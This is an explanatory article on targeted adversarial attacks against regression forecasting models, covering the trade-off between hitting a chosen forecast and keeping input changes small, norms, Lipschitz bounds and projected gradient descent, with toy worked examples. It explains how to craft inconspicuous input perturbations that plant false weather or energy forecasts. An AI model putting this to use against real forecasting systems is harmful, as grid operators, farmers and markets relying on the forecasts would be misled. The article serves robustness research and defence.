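# Adversarial Attacks on Regression Models: The Trade-off Between Reaching a Target Forecast and Keeping Input Changes Small

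## What a targeted attack on a regression model is

A targeted attack on a regression model changes the model's input so that the model predicts a value the attacker has chosen. Regression models predict numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, the angle of a steering wheel or the output of a wind farm. The attacker does not alter the model itself, and usually keeps the changes to the input as small as possible so that neither people nor automatic checks notice them. Researchers have studied such attacks far more on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, than on regression models. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, suggest that one reason is that regression models lack the clear boundaries between answers that classifiers have, which makes it harder to define an attack or judge how well it worked.

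The motive is often money. In *FABLE*, a study of attacks on weather forecasting models, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who plants a false forecast of heavy rain over a major farming region. Farmers delay planting, prices move, and the attacker gains from investments made beforehand. To profit this way, the attacker needs a believable forecast that is wrong in a particular direction and by a particular amount.

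### The model, the forecast and the attacker

A regression model is a function f that turns a list of input numbers x into one or more output numbers f(x). Training adjusts f so that its outputs are close, on average, to the true values y. When the true values are in the future, f(x) is a forecast.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked a neural network that predicts Germany's total wind power generation for each of the next eight hours. For each hour, the network takes in 42,500 numbers, which make up five maps of predicted wind speed, each a grid of 100 by 85 cells. It outputs a single number, the power generated as a share of installed capacity, from 0 (no turbine is producing) to 1 (all turbines are running at full output). Forecasting models often draw such weather data from public sources, which a hacker could corrupt.

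The attacker adds small positive or negative numbers to some or all of the inputs. Together these additions are called the perturbation, δ, and they change the input from x to x + δ. The model's prediction from the unaltered input, f(x), is the original forecast, and its prediction from the altered input, f(x + δ), is the attacked forecast. The attack happens while the model is in use. Corrupting the training data instead is called a poisoning attack and is a separate subject.

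How well the attacker can choose δ depends on what he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he knows its architecture and all its trained parameters. He can therefore compute the gradient, which measures how fast the forecast changes with each input, and use it to push the forecast towards his target. The standard procedure for this is projected gradient descent. In a grey-box attack, he has only part of this knowledge. In a black-box attack, he can only feed inputs to the model and observe its outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model.

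Most research on targeted regression attacks assumes white-box access, and whether that is reasonable depends on the field. Deng and colleagues defend the assumption for weather forecasting because Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others have published the architectures and trained parameters of their leading models. They add that white-box attacks show the worst case, which someone testing a model needs to know. In energy forecasting, by contrast, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) treats black-box attacks as the realistic case and uses white-box attacks only as a supplement. White-box results are best read as measuring a model's weakness against a very well-informed attacker, and an ordinary attacker would probably be less successful.

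### Why success is a distance

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to stop recognising a cat. The classifier returns the category with the highest score, so the label either stays the same or changes when another category's score overtakes that of "cat". Researchers can therefore measure the classifier's robustness with one number, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), for instance, looks for this smallest perturbation. If it is small, the classifier is fragile.

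This approach fails for a regression model because almost any perturbation, however small, changes the forecast slightly. The smallest perturbation that changes the forecast is therefore effectively zero, and finding it gives no information about the model. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) summarize this in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* by saying that regression has no natural margin. The attacker also can't choose a target from a short list of wrong answers, because there are infinitely many possible outputs, as Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Interaction Attack*.

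One solution is to set a boundary for success, since regression has no natural one. According to *UniAda* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, researchers normally count a regression attack as successful when it shifts the prediction by more than a preset threshold. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) did this in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, where they added artificial fog to road images to mislead models that predict steering angles. The attacker sets a minimum deviation, and the fog has to change the predicted angle by at least that much. Koren and colleagues instead allowed a tolerance around a target movement. Their models predict how one person will respond to another's movements, and the attack tries to turn, for example, a predicted handshake into a punch. The output only had to be recognisable as a punch, so they used an informal survey to help set the tolerance.

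A threshold gives a yes-or-no measure of success, but the answer depends on where the researcher sets it. An attack that turns the wheel by 0.4 radians succeeds if the threshold is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.5. Reporting the distance itself is more informative but still not enough, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole input can often get the forecast he wants. Suppose one attack lands within 0.02 of its target after a drastic change to the wind maps, while another lands within 0.10 after a change that nobody would notice. Neither attack is better on both measures, so a useful result has to report both how close the forecast came to the target and how much the input changed.

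### Three kinds of goal

Attacks on classifiers aim either for any wrong label or for one particular label. Heinrich and colleagues argue that this division does not carry over to continuous outputs, and they propose three categories. In each, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ from a permitted set, usually all perturbations up to a certain size. L is a measure of the distance between two forecasts, such as the squared difference.

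An **untargeted** attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible:

maximise L( f(x + δ), y )

Here y is the true value, but an attacker who acts before the event does not know how much wind will blow. Deng and colleagues therefore define the untargeted goal as distance from the original forecast. Balda and colleagues make the same substitution, assuming that a good model's forecast is close to the truth. At the start of the attack, the attacked and original forecasts are identical, so the distance between them and its gradient are both zero, and the attacker cannot use the gradient to choose a direction. Balda and colleagues therefore start from a small random perturbation.

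A more serious weakness is that the attacker has no control over where the forecast ends up. Because the attack maximizes error without constraining the forecast, predicted wind power can exceed the country's installed capacity or jump up and down from hour to hour. A grid operator who sees such a forecast will suspect a fault and discard it, so the attack fails however large the error.

A **semi-targeted** attack adds limits. The attacker still wants as much error as he can get, but only inside a range with a lower end a and an upper end b:

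maximise L( f(x + δ), y ), subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b

Heinrich and colleagues tried four ranges, each a quarter of the scale from zero to full capacity. An attacker might also set a different kind of target, such as capping the total error so that it stays inconspicuous, or requiring only that the forecast be too high.

A **targeted** attack replaces the true value with a value of the attacker's own, the adversarial target t, and turns the maximum into a minimum:

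minimise L( f(x + δ), t )

The target can be a single number or a whole pattern. Heinrich and colleagues used four eight-hour patterns of wind power. Three were realistic (rising, falling and constant), and the fourth was a zigzag, included to test how arbitrarily they could change the forecast. Arce and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a probability distribution instead of a single figure, where the attacker can target the distribution's average or its entire shape. The attacker doesn't need to know the future, because he chooses the target t himself. If t is plausible and the attacked forecast comes close to it, the forecast will look plausible too.

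"Targeted" and "untargeted" describe an attack's objective, which can differ from the attacker's motive. The attackers in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* only want to make energy forecasts less accurate, which is an untargeted goal. But they cannot know the true values, so they run a targeted attack with the target set to zero.

### Measuring the change to the input

A perturbation of the German wind maps is a list of 42,500 numbers. A norm is a rule for expressing the size of that list as a single number. Three norms are common. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value.

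Take a perturbation of four wind speeds, (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Its L1 norm is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Its L2 norm is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. Its L-infinity norm is 0.4. Now spread the same total evenly over the four entries:

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175) | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The two changes are equally large under the L1 norm, but the concentrated one is more than twice as large as the evenly spread one under the L-infinity norm. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 could therefore use only the evenly spread change.

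The choice of norm shapes the attack. Balda and colleagues show that a limit on the L1 norm favours perturbations that change only a few entries, in the extreme case a single pixel of an image. A limit on the L-infinity norm caps the change to each entry but lets all of them change at once. If an attacker shifts each of the 42,500 wind speeds by 0.15, the L-infinity norm is only 0.15, while the L2 norm is about 31 and the L1 norm is 6,375. A perturbation size is therefore close to meaningless unless the norm is named, and even then it may be ambiguous. Deng and colleagues define closeness as the L1 norm, which is a sum, but the figures they report are so small that they look like averages per input value.

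Before training, researchers usually standardise the data by subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values scatter around the mean. A standardised wind speed of 1 is thus one standard deviation above average. Most limits on perturbations are in these units, and converting them to physical units requires the standard deviation.

Heinrich and colleagues allowed each wind speed to change by at most 0.15 standard deviations, which they equate with about 0.5 metres per second. They based this limit on a turbine common in Germany. On the steepest part of its power curve, a change of that size should alter the output by no more than 10 per cent of rated power. If the forecast moves much further than that, the model is responding to the perturbation more strongly than the physics of a turbine justifies.

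The perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to the input, and the perturbation size, which is the change actually made, can be far smaller. Deng and colleagues set the bound at 2.5 standard deviations. One standard deviation in their global temperature data is about 21 kelvin, which is high because they computed it over all places and times together, from the poles to the tropics. The bound therefore permits a change of more than 50 kelvin at any one place and time. Their own method used very little of this allowance. Its reported closeness of 0.0087, if that is an average, amounts to less than 0.2 kelvin per value.

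### Target error and perturbation size

Target error is the distance between the attacked forecast and the adversarial target. Like perturbation size, it depends on the measure used. Suppose the attacker wants the forecast for two hours to be 0.60 and 0.70 of installed capacity, and the attacked forecast is 0.57 and 0.66. It misses by 0.03 and 0.04. Deng and colleagues add up the absolute differences, which gives a target error of 0.07. Heinrich and colleagues use the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference, which gives about 0.035.

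A target error of 0.035 should be judged against the original forecast's distance from the target. In the example, that distance was about 0.35 by the same measure, so the attack closed nine-tenths of the gap. If it had been 0.04, the attacker would have gained very little. Target error also measures how close the attacker came to the target, not how much harm the attack did to the grid operator relying on the forecast. As Heinrich and colleagues stress, an attack can fall well short of its target and still ruin the forecast.

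An attacker can limit either the perturbation or the target error and minimize the other. Heinrich and colleagues bound the size of the perturbation and minimize the target error within that bound. Koren and colleagues set the target error they will tolerate and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. In both cases, the attacker can move the forecast only by perturbing the input, so a tighter limit on the perturbation usually leaves the attacked forecast further from the target. A looser limit lets the forecast get closer but makes the altered input easier to tell from the real one.

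## Why a closer hit needs a larger input change

The conflict between target error and perturbation size follows from four premises, which hold for most regression models and most targets:

1. A larger perturbation bound permits every input that a smaller one permits.
2. The target differs from the original forecast.
3. The model's sensitivity is finite, so a small change to the input cannot move the forecast far.
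4. Some altered input does produce the target.

Raising the bound on the input change only adds options, so the attacker's best result cannot get worse. When the bound is very small, no allowed change moves the forecast far enough to reach the target. As the bound grows, the smallest achievable target error falls from its starting value, and it reaches zero once the bound is large enough.

### The trade-off curve

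Write E(ε) for the lowest target error that any perturbation of size ε or less can achieve:

E(ε) = minimum of |f(x + δ) − t|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the attacker's chosen norm. The trade-off curve plots E against ε. At ε = 0 the attacker can't change the input, so the curve starts at |f(x) − t|, the gap between the original forecast and the target. As ε increases, the curve can fall or stay level, but it can't rise. For example, if the best perturbation of size at most 0.1 leaves a target error of 0.3, a bound of 0.2 still permits the same perturbation, so E(0.2) is at most 0.3.

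Heinrich and colleagues fix the bound on the input change, which is the horizontal axis of this curve, while Koren and colleagues fix the target error, which is the vertical axis. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), a study of models that turn recordings of brain activity into numbers, also fixes the target error. It defines the attack as the smallest L2 change that raises the output to at least a chosen amount above the true value.

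A curve that never rises could still be flat, or could drop to zero almost at once. Its steepness depends on the model's sensitivity.

### The least change that can reach a target

The Lipschitz constant of a model, L, is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it loosely as a limit on the model's slope: if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most L times ε.

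Now suppose a perturbation δ hits the target exactly, so that f(x + δ) = t. Putting x + δ in place of x′ gives |t − f(x)| ≤ L ‖δ‖, and dividing by L gives

‖δ‖ ≥ |t − f(x)| / L

If the original forecast is 0.35 of installed capacity, the target is 0.65 and L is 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.15. If the attacker accepts a target error of 0.10, the forecast has to move only 0.20, and the minimum perturbation drops to 0.10. The same inequality keeps the trade-off curve E(ε) on or above the line |t − f(x)| − Lε, which starts at the original gap and falls by L for each unit of ε.

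Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture this limit as a double cone. Two lines pass through the model's current output, one rising and one falling with slope L, and the output must stay between them. They studied classifiers, where the attacker must close the gap between the current category's score and a rival's. In regression, the gap is between the current output and the target, so the attacker sets it by choosing the target. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, apply the same limit directly to regression models, where an attack can move the output by at most the Lipschitz constant times the perturbation size.

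No attack can reach the target with an input change smaller than this minimum, but the change needed may be much larger. This is because L measures the model's steepest slope anywhere in its input space, and the slope may be much gentler around the input under attack. L is also hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative values with zero. No known efficient method works on every such network. Researchers therefore compute an upper limit on L or estimate it, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) surveys their methods.

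Overestimating L is safe because it only lowers the guaranteed minimum input change. Underestimating L can make the calculated minimum too high, so that a real attack succeeds with a smaller change. Methods based on sampling carry this risk. Weng and colleagues, for example, estimate L from gradients at randomly chosen points near the input, so their CLEVER score estimates the minimum but does not guarantee it.

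Ignoring distant inputs gives a tighter minimum for the input change. If L, the upper limit on the model's sensitivity, applies only within a radius R of the original input, the guaranteed minimum is |t − f(x)| / L or R, whichever is smaller. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports local upper limits that are much tighter than global ones. As the region shrinks, these limits approach the sensitivity calculated directly from the model's derivatives at the input.

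The slope at the original input gives an estimate of the required input change, which can be too high or too low. The Lipschitz constant, the maximum steepness over a range of inputs, gives a lower bound. For example, if a model squares its single input, an input of 1 gives a forecast of 1. To reach a target of 4, the attacker has to raise the input to 2, a change of 1. The slope at the original input is 2, so assuming a constant slope gives an estimate of 3/2 = 1.5. Between inputs of 0 and 2, the slope never exceeds 4, so the change must be at least 3/4 = 0.75. Over all possible inputs, the slope has no upper limit, so this method gives no positive lower bound.

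A defender who wants targets to require larger input changes would like L to be small, but can't reduce it to zero. Nguyen and Raff note that a model with a constant output is immune to attack but useless. A regression model has to respond to real changes in its inputs, since the quantity it predicts varies with them. A small L is also not enough protection if the attacker wants only a small shift. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives a minimum of the same form for classifiers and notes that the gap has to be large as well.

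### A linear model, solved exactly

Take a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as a weighted average of today's readings at three stations:

f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃

All three stations read 10 degrees, so the forecast is 10. The attacker wants it to be 12, so he needs changes δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ for which 0.5δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + 0.2δ₃ = 2. Many combinations satisfy this equation, and which one is smallest depends on the norm.

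Under the L-infinity norm, only the largest single change counts. Once the attacker has changed one reading, he can change the other two by the same amount without increasing the norm, so he should change all three. If he raises each by ε, the forecast rises by (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)ε = ε, so he needs ε = 2 to raise it by 2.

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the temperature changes at all stations. Changing the first station by one degree moves the forecast by 0.5, more than the same change at any other station, so the attacker keeps the total smallest by changing only that station. To move the forecast by 2, the attacker must change it by 2/0.5 = 4 degrees.

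Under the L2 norm, each change is proportional to the station's weight. The perturbation is about (2.63, 1.58, 1.05), which has an L2 norm of about 3.24.

| Norm limiting the attacker | Largest forecast shift per unit of size | Smallest perturbation size | Altered readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 | 2 | (12, 12, 12) |
| L2 | √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.616 | 3.24 | (12.63, 11.58, 11.05) |
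| L1 | 0.5 | 4 | (14, 10, 10) |

The sizes 2, 3.24 and 4 are measured in different norms (L-infinity, L2 and L1), so they do not show that the L-infinity attacker makes the smallest change. His perturbation, (2, 2, 2), has an L2 size of 3.46 and an L1 size of 6, which are larger than the 3.24 and 4 needed under those norms.

If the bound is too tight to reach the target, the attacker uses the same pattern with smaller changes. With an L-infinity bound of 0.5, he raises each reading to 10.5, so the forecast rises to 10.5 and misses the target by 1.5. In this example, the trade-off curve is a straight line, E(ε) = 2 − ε, until it reaches zero at ε = 2. Under the L1 norm, the line is half as steep and reaches zero at ε = 4.

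The second column of the table contains three familiar quantities. They are the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), paired in reverse with the norms that limit the attacker. Each is the dual norm of the weights, which *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines for any norm as

‖w‖\* = maximum of w·δ, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

The dual norm is the largest shift in the forecast that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. The reversal occurs because a limit on each input separately lets the attacker change every input by the full amount, so the weights add up. If the limit applies to the total change instead, the attacker does best by putting all of it into the input with the largest weight, so only that weight counts.

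For a linear model the dual norm of the weights is the Lipschitz constant, and the minimum from the previous subsection becomes exact:

smallest ‖δ‖ = |t − f(x)| / ‖w‖\*

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which states that |w·δ| is never more than ‖w‖\* ‖δ‖. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) give the perturbations that make the two sides equal and use them to analyse untargeted attacks on linear regression. They find that the worst squared error under a bound ε is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖w‖\*)², where y is the true value. An untargeted attacker can therefore add ε‖w‖\* to the existing error, while a targeted attacker can reduce the gap to the target by up to the same amount and gains nothing from a larger bound once the gap is closed.

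For a nonlinear model, the gradient at the original input replaces the weights. Balda and colleagues estimate that, for classifiers, the size of the perturbation must be roughly the gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient. They solve the problem both for a fixed bound on the perturbation and for a fixed goal. Under this approximation, the two solutions point in the same direction and differ only in length.

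### Several outputs at once

When the target consists of several numbers, the gradient becomes a table called the Jacobian, J, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. For a small perturbation δ, the outputs change by approximately Jδ.

Let d be the change the attacker wants in the outputs. If the model has more inputs than outputs, many perturbations usually satisfy Jδ = d. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, use the one with the smallest L2 norm, along with its squared size:

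δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

Their attack targets classifiers with several output scores, but this step treats the scores as plain numbers, so it applies unchanged to regression. The matrix in front of d is the pseudoinverse of J. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) reaches the same solution from numerical analysis, where "backward error" is the smallest change to a problem's input that would make an approximate answer exactly right. In an attack, the output the attacker has chosen takes the place of the approximate answer.

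A model with two inputs, a and b, illustrates the formula's implications. It forecasts the first hour as 0.6a + 0.4b and the second as 0.4a + 0.6b.

| Desired change in the two forecasts | Required change in (a, b) | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | 1.41 |
| (+1, −1) | (+5, −5) | 7.07 |
| (+3, +1) | (+7, −3) | 7.62 |

Raising both forecasts is cheap, because both respond to the inputs in nearly the same way. Pushing them apart costs five times as much for an output change of the same length. The attacker has to move the inputs in opposite directions, and most of the effect cancels. (Holding one hour still while moving the other mixes the two patterns, and its cost per unit of output change lies between theirs.)

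A single sensitivity figure does not capture this difference. Balda and colleagues show that the largest output change possible under an L2 bound is the bound times the largest singular value of J. The singular values are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks perturbations in its principal directions. In the example, they are 1 for moving the forecasts together and 0.2 for moving them apart. The Lipschitz constant is the larger of the two, so it implies that the pattern (+1, −1) needs an input change of at least 1.41. This is correct, but the change actually needed is five times as large.

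A forecast closer to the original may need a larger input change than one farther away. Tondi and colleagues build their attack around this fact, since someone attacking a classifier can choose any set of scores that gives the desired label. Suppose someone attacking the two-hour model would accept a forecast change of either (+1.5, +1.5) or (+0.5, −0.5). The first moves the forecast three times as far but needs a smaller perturbation (2.12 instead of 3.54).

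With several outputs, the trade-off curve of even a linear model can bend. For example, the pattern (+3, +1) starts with a target error of 3.16, measured as straight-line distance. With an L2 bound of 3, the best perturbation raises the two forecasts by about 2.00 and 1.53, which reduces the error by almost two-thirds, to 1.13. Most of this reduction comes from raising both forecasts together. Getting the spacing between the two hours right takes a further 4.6 units of perturbation, so an attacker who accepts the wrong spacing needs less than half the perturbation of an exact hit.

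Some patterns cannot be reached with any perturbation. If the model forecast both hours as 0.5a + 0.5b, the two forecasts would always be equal, so no perturbation could produce the pattern (+3, +1). JJᵀ would then have no inverse. A more general form of the pseudoinverse still finds the closest attainable result, which is (+2, +2), but each hour is off by 1 however large the bound is. Tondi and colleagues have to assume that the outputs do not depend on one another in this way, and they checked the assumption in their experiments.

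All of this is exact only for linear models. In a neural network, the Jacobian changes as the input changes, so a perturbation calculated in one step may miss the target. When that happens, Tondi and colleagues take a small step in the calculated direction, recompute the Jacobian and repeat. One of the methods Beerens and Higham describe also works in small steps for this reason.

### When many inputs make a target cheap

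In the three-station model, the forecast could rise no faster than the readings. In a model with thousands of inputs, it can rise much faster, because an attacker under an L-infinity bound can change every input at once. How much faster depends on how the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose a linear model has d inputs, each with a weight of 1/√d. The weights add up to d/√d = √d, so to shift the forecast by 2, each input needs to change by only 2/√d. If each weight is 1/d instead, the weights add up to 1, and each input needs to change by 2 however many inputs there are.

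| Number of inputs | Change per input, weights of 1/√d | Change per input, weights of 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 |

An attacker can move the forecast further by coordinating the changes to the inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the effects of adversarial changes to different inputs add up, whereas those of random noise largely cancel. In the model with 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01, raising every input by 0.02 moves the forecast by 2. Randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.02 typically moves it by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

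Weights of around 1/√d are common at the start of training because engineers usually set a network's initial weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. This keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that for many standard networks, this initialisation makes the L1 norm of the loss gradient grow with √d before training begins. Their evidence for trained networks is experimental and comes from image classifiers. The dependence on d persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

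Training can also produce such weights because they make good forecasts. Ribeiro and Schön construct a regression problem in which each of m inputs contains only a weak signal of the quantity to be predicted. The best model gives every input a weight of 1/√m, which amplifies the signal while most of the noise cancels. As m grows, the model's ordinary squared error falls in proportion to 1/m, but its squared error under an L-infinity attack with a fixed bound grows at least in proportion to m. By contrast, a model that averages d equally good thermometers gives each a weight of 1/d. It does not amplify the signal, so extra thermometers do not make it easier to attack.

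Measured in the L2 norm, the size of this attack does not depend on the number of inputs. Weights of 1/√d have an L2 norm of 1, so the smallest perturbation that shifts the output by 2 always has an L2 size of 2. It still changes every input by 2/√d, so as d grows, each change shrinks but more inputs are changed. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which adding inputs makes a linear model more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks and, once the inputs outnumber the training examples, less vulnerable to L2 attacks. Whether having many inputs makes a model fragile therefore depends on the norm and the trained weights, so the German model's 42,500 wind speeds are not enough to tell whether it is fragile.

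### Where the premises fail

A larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does only if the rest of the attack, including the norm, stays the same. For example, the perturbation (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) satisfies an L-infinity bound of 0.5 but exceeds an L2 bound of 0.6, because its L2 norm is about 0.87. Adding a restriction along with the larger bound, such as leaving some inputs unchanged, can also raise the lowest attainable target error.

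Models whose output jumps do not have finite sensitivity. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives one fixed answer for each outcome. A tree might predict 0.40 of capacity when the wind speed is below 10 metres per second and 0.70 otherwise. At a wind speed of 9.99, a change of 0.01 raises the forecast by 0.30, and at 9.9999 a change of 0.0001 does the same. No finite L covers every such case, so the Lipschitz argument gives no guarantee. At a wind speed of 7, the attacker cannot move the forecast with any bound below 3. The trade-off curve for this tree is flat except for one vertical drop. It still never rises, but a closer hit needs a larger change only at that drop.

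If the original forecast already equals the target, the best perturbation is none at all, and there is no trade-off. When the two are close, the target error is small even without a perturbation, so it means little unless the original gap between forecast and target is also known.

For an unreachable target, the curve levels off above zero. If the attacker wants the small tree to predict 0.60, the closest possible prediction is 0.70, so a target error of 0.10 remains under any bound. A neural network whose last step confines its output to between 0 and 1 can't predict 1.2, so its target error never falls below 0.2. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) studies which types of network can produce every possible output, mostly for networks with the same number of inputs and outputs. It proves that two-layer networks with ReLU or the similar GeLU units are not generally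 guaranteed to do this. Networks that rescale the input to each block and then add the block's result back to the original input, a standard design in language models, can produce every output for almost any setting of their parameters. The paper stresses that even when a suitable input exists, there may be no efficient way to find it. The input may also be too far from the original one for an attacker with a bound to use.

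E(ε) is also the lowest error that a perfect search would find, but real attacks on neural networks do not search perfectly. An attack that follows the gradient can settle on a perturbation that no small adjustment improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. On the decision tree, such an attack fails completely because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. The measured curve stays flat even when the wind speed is 9.99, just short of the jump. The error an attack achieves is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest attainable error, and does not show how much lower that error might be. Weng and colleagues make the equivalent point about classifiers, where the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest one that would work.

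Measured curves therefore lie on or above the true curve. A measured curve can rise as the bound grows, which the true curve cannot do, and a rise indicates that the search did worse under the larger bound. The researcher can correct this by carrying forward the best perturbation from the smaller bound, which the larger bound also permits. The Lipschitz minimum limits the true curve from below. With an original gap of 0.30, an L of 2 and a bound of 0.10, no attack can bring the target error below 0.10. If the best attack so far leaves an error of 0.18, the true value lies between 0.10 and 0.18, and a stronger attack or a tighter estimate of L would narrow that range.

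## How the perturbation bound and the penalty weight set the balance

Before computing an attack, the attacker has to decide how much perturbation to accept to bring the forecast closer to the target. The attacker can require the forecast to match the target exactly, set a perturbation bound, or choose a penalty weight, which determines how heavily perturbation size counts relative to target error.

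### Three ways to pose the problem

| Problem | What the attacker minimises | What he fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | ‖δ‖ | The forecast: f(x + δ) = t |
| Bounded | Target error | The bound: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Weighted | ‖δ‖ + c × target error | The weight: c |

Solving the smallest-perturbation problem gives the perturbation size at which the trade-off curve first reaches zero error, and solving the bounded problem gives the error on the curve at one value of ε. In the weighted problem, the attacker chooses only the rate at which he trades perturbation size for error, and that rate determines both the size and the error.

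Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a classifier assign a chosen label, with every pixel still in its valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the chosen label, and searched for a suitable weight. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum but compared seven formulas for the loss. The worst formula gave perturbations about three times as large as the best.

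The two papers put the weight c on different terms. Szegedy and colleagues multiply the size by c, so a larger c gives a smaller perturbation, while Carlini and Wagner multiply the error by c, so a larger c brings the output closer to the goal. Either convention works, because minimising size + c × error gives the same answer as minimising (1/c) × size + error. But a weight of 10 in one paper can be equivalent to 0.1 in another.

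Researchers often move between the three problems. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) start from the smallest-perturbation problem and replace it with the bounded one because the models' outputs are real numbers. The bounded problem is hard to solve directly, so they solve the weighted one, trying different values of c until the perturbation satisfies the bound.

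An attacker can also ignore perturbation size. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) first did this to FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They tried to make the 24-hour forecast match the weather at 120 hours, and the attacked temperature forecast was closer to that target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. They consider this attack impractical because a meteorologist could easily notice the altered data.

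### Why the attacker minimises a distance

An image classifier assigns the same label to a whole region of possible images, so a search for a target label succeeds as soon as it enters that label's region. The inputs for which a regression model predicts exactly 0.65 usually form a surface instead, much as the points exactly 100 metres above sea level form a line on a map. A search that moves in finite steps will almost always land slightly to one side of that surface.

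The surface may also lie outside the perturbation bound, or not exist. The attacker can still look for the forecast nearest to the target, which may give him most of what he wanted, as when he gets 0.64 instead of 0.65.

The distance between the forecast and the target also gives the attacker a gradient to follow, whereas a test for exact equality fails almost everywhere and provides no useful gradient. If he only needs the forecast to be high enough, he can use a one-sided distance, which is zero for every forecast above the target and so restores a region of successful inputs. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* takes this approach.

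### Projected gradient descent step by step

Projected gradient descent is the usual way to solve the bounded problem approximately. In the version that Heinrich and colleagues used on wind power forecasts, the attacker starts from the original input and repeats three operations:

1. He computes the gradient of the target error with respect to every input.
2. He moves every input by a fixed step, α, in whichever direction reduces the error.
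3. He clips the result: any input that is now more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit.

In symbols, with k counting the steps:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ − α × sign(gradient of the target error at x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

The earlier three-station temperature model has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, readings of 10 degrees and a target of 12. The attacker minimises the squared target error with a bound of 0.5 and a step of 0.2. The gradient at the start is 2 × (10 − 12) × (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−2, −1.2, −0.8). Because all three entries are negative, raising any reading reduces the error, so the attacker raises them all to 10.2 and then to 10.4. A third step would take them to 10.6, but clipping returns them to 10.5. The forecast then stays at 10.5, the closest it can get to the target within this bound.

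The step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so the first and third stations' readings both move by 0.2, even though the first station has two and a half times the weight of the third. A sign-based step suits an L-infinity bound. Under an L2 bound, the attacker would normally step along the gradient itself and shrink the whole perturbation whenever it exceeded the bound.

Some attacks also clip inputs to a valid range, for example to prevent negative wind speeds. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum between steps, because clipping changes the input without correcting the momentum. They instead write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over v.

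An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. On the temperature model, an ε of 2 hits the target exactly, but an ε of 4 raises the forecast to 14, as far from the target as the original forecast was. Repeated small steps prevent such a large overshoot because the gradient changes sign as soon as the forecast passes the target.

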